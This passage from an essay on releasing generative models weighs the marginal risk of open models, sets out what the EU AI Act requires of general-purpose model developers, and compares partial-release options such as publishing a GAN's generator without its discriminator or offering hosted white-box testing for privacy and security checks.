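Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, the harm people could do with a published model beyond what they could already do with closed models or older tools, after allowing for existing defences. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, such as disinformation and voice cloning, and found that most of it did not establish how much risk open models add.

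Releases differ in how much they add to the risk of attacks on the models themselves. Releasing another generator that uses Stable Diffusion's unchanged autoencoder gives attackers no new encoder to study, but a hospital that publishes a VAE's decoder may expose patients who would not otherwise be exposed.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and this is the best argument for restriction. A developer who publishes too little can release more later, as DeepMind did after six months. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a model trained on private records when nobody has measured the marginal risk, but it is less justified if the developer refuses to let anyone measure it.

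Commercial reasons for secrecy are legitimate too, and Google's researchers stated theirs openly. The AlphaFold 3 letter accepts that companies may profit from their inventions. It objects to a company taking the credit that comes with a scientific publication without letting readers reproduce the results.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not oblige any developer to publish weights or training code. Since 2 August 2025 it has required those who put new general-purpose models on the European market to do four things:

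- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the training content

The documentation covers the architecture, the number of weights and what the training was designed to optimise, but the public has a right only to the summary.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and who publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, are exempt from the first two duties but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, so a model released under terms like AlphaFold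 3's would not be exempt.

The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers of systemic-risk models should also let independent evaluators test them in most cases. These rules give access to regulators and chosen evaluators, but ordinary researchers gain no right to test the models. The rules also do not cover most of the models in the experiments described here, because the guidelines use $10^{23}$ calculations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, far more than a hospital would need to train a small VAE or GAN.

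### Releasing some of the parts

With so little that the law compels them to publish, developers can choose which needs to meet.

| What the developer offers | Rerunning the result | Checking security | Building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and loss function, without weights | Only by training a new model | Not for the original model | Only after training a new model |
| Code, and a model trained on public data | The method, but not the original result | Weaknesses of the method, but not of the original weights | Yes, starting from the substitute |
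| A GAN's generator, without the discriminator | Tests on generated samples | Yes, for the generator | Yes, though fine-tuning is harder |
| Hosted white-box testing | Tests on the finished model | Yes, for approved testers | Very little |

Publishing the architecture and the loss function tells attackers little they don't already know, though it helps them train a surrogate or a well-matched reference model. It also lets other scientists criticise the method and, with enough money, rebuild it. The description should include every setting. The missing learning rates in Google's cancer paper hindered honest readers but would have made little difference to someone who had stolen the weights.

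A substitute model trained on public data lets people run the code and look for flaws in the design without access to private records. It can show whether the code does what the paper describes, although, as Google's researchers pointed out, small public collections of breast X-rays give a very limited picture of how well a system works in the clinic. Before releasing the substitute, the developer should check how closely the public data resemble the private data. If the resemblance is close, the substitute is the kind of reference model that Chen and colleagues used for calibration, and it could make membership inference against the private model's samples more accurate.

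Releasing a GAN's generator without its discriminator loses the least openness and reproducibility for the protection it gives. The discriminator leaked the most about hospital patients, but users don't need it to generate samples, search for backdoors or trace pictures. A plain VAE doesn't allow this separation, because its decoder both makes the pictures and reveals the training records.

Hosted white-box testing suits models whose weights are too sensitive to hand over. Approved testers could run gradient attacks on an encoder, or search a generator for hidden outputs, without taking a copy of the model. They would need to know that they are testing the model customers use. The host could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and let the testers confirm it on both the test machine and the one serving customers.
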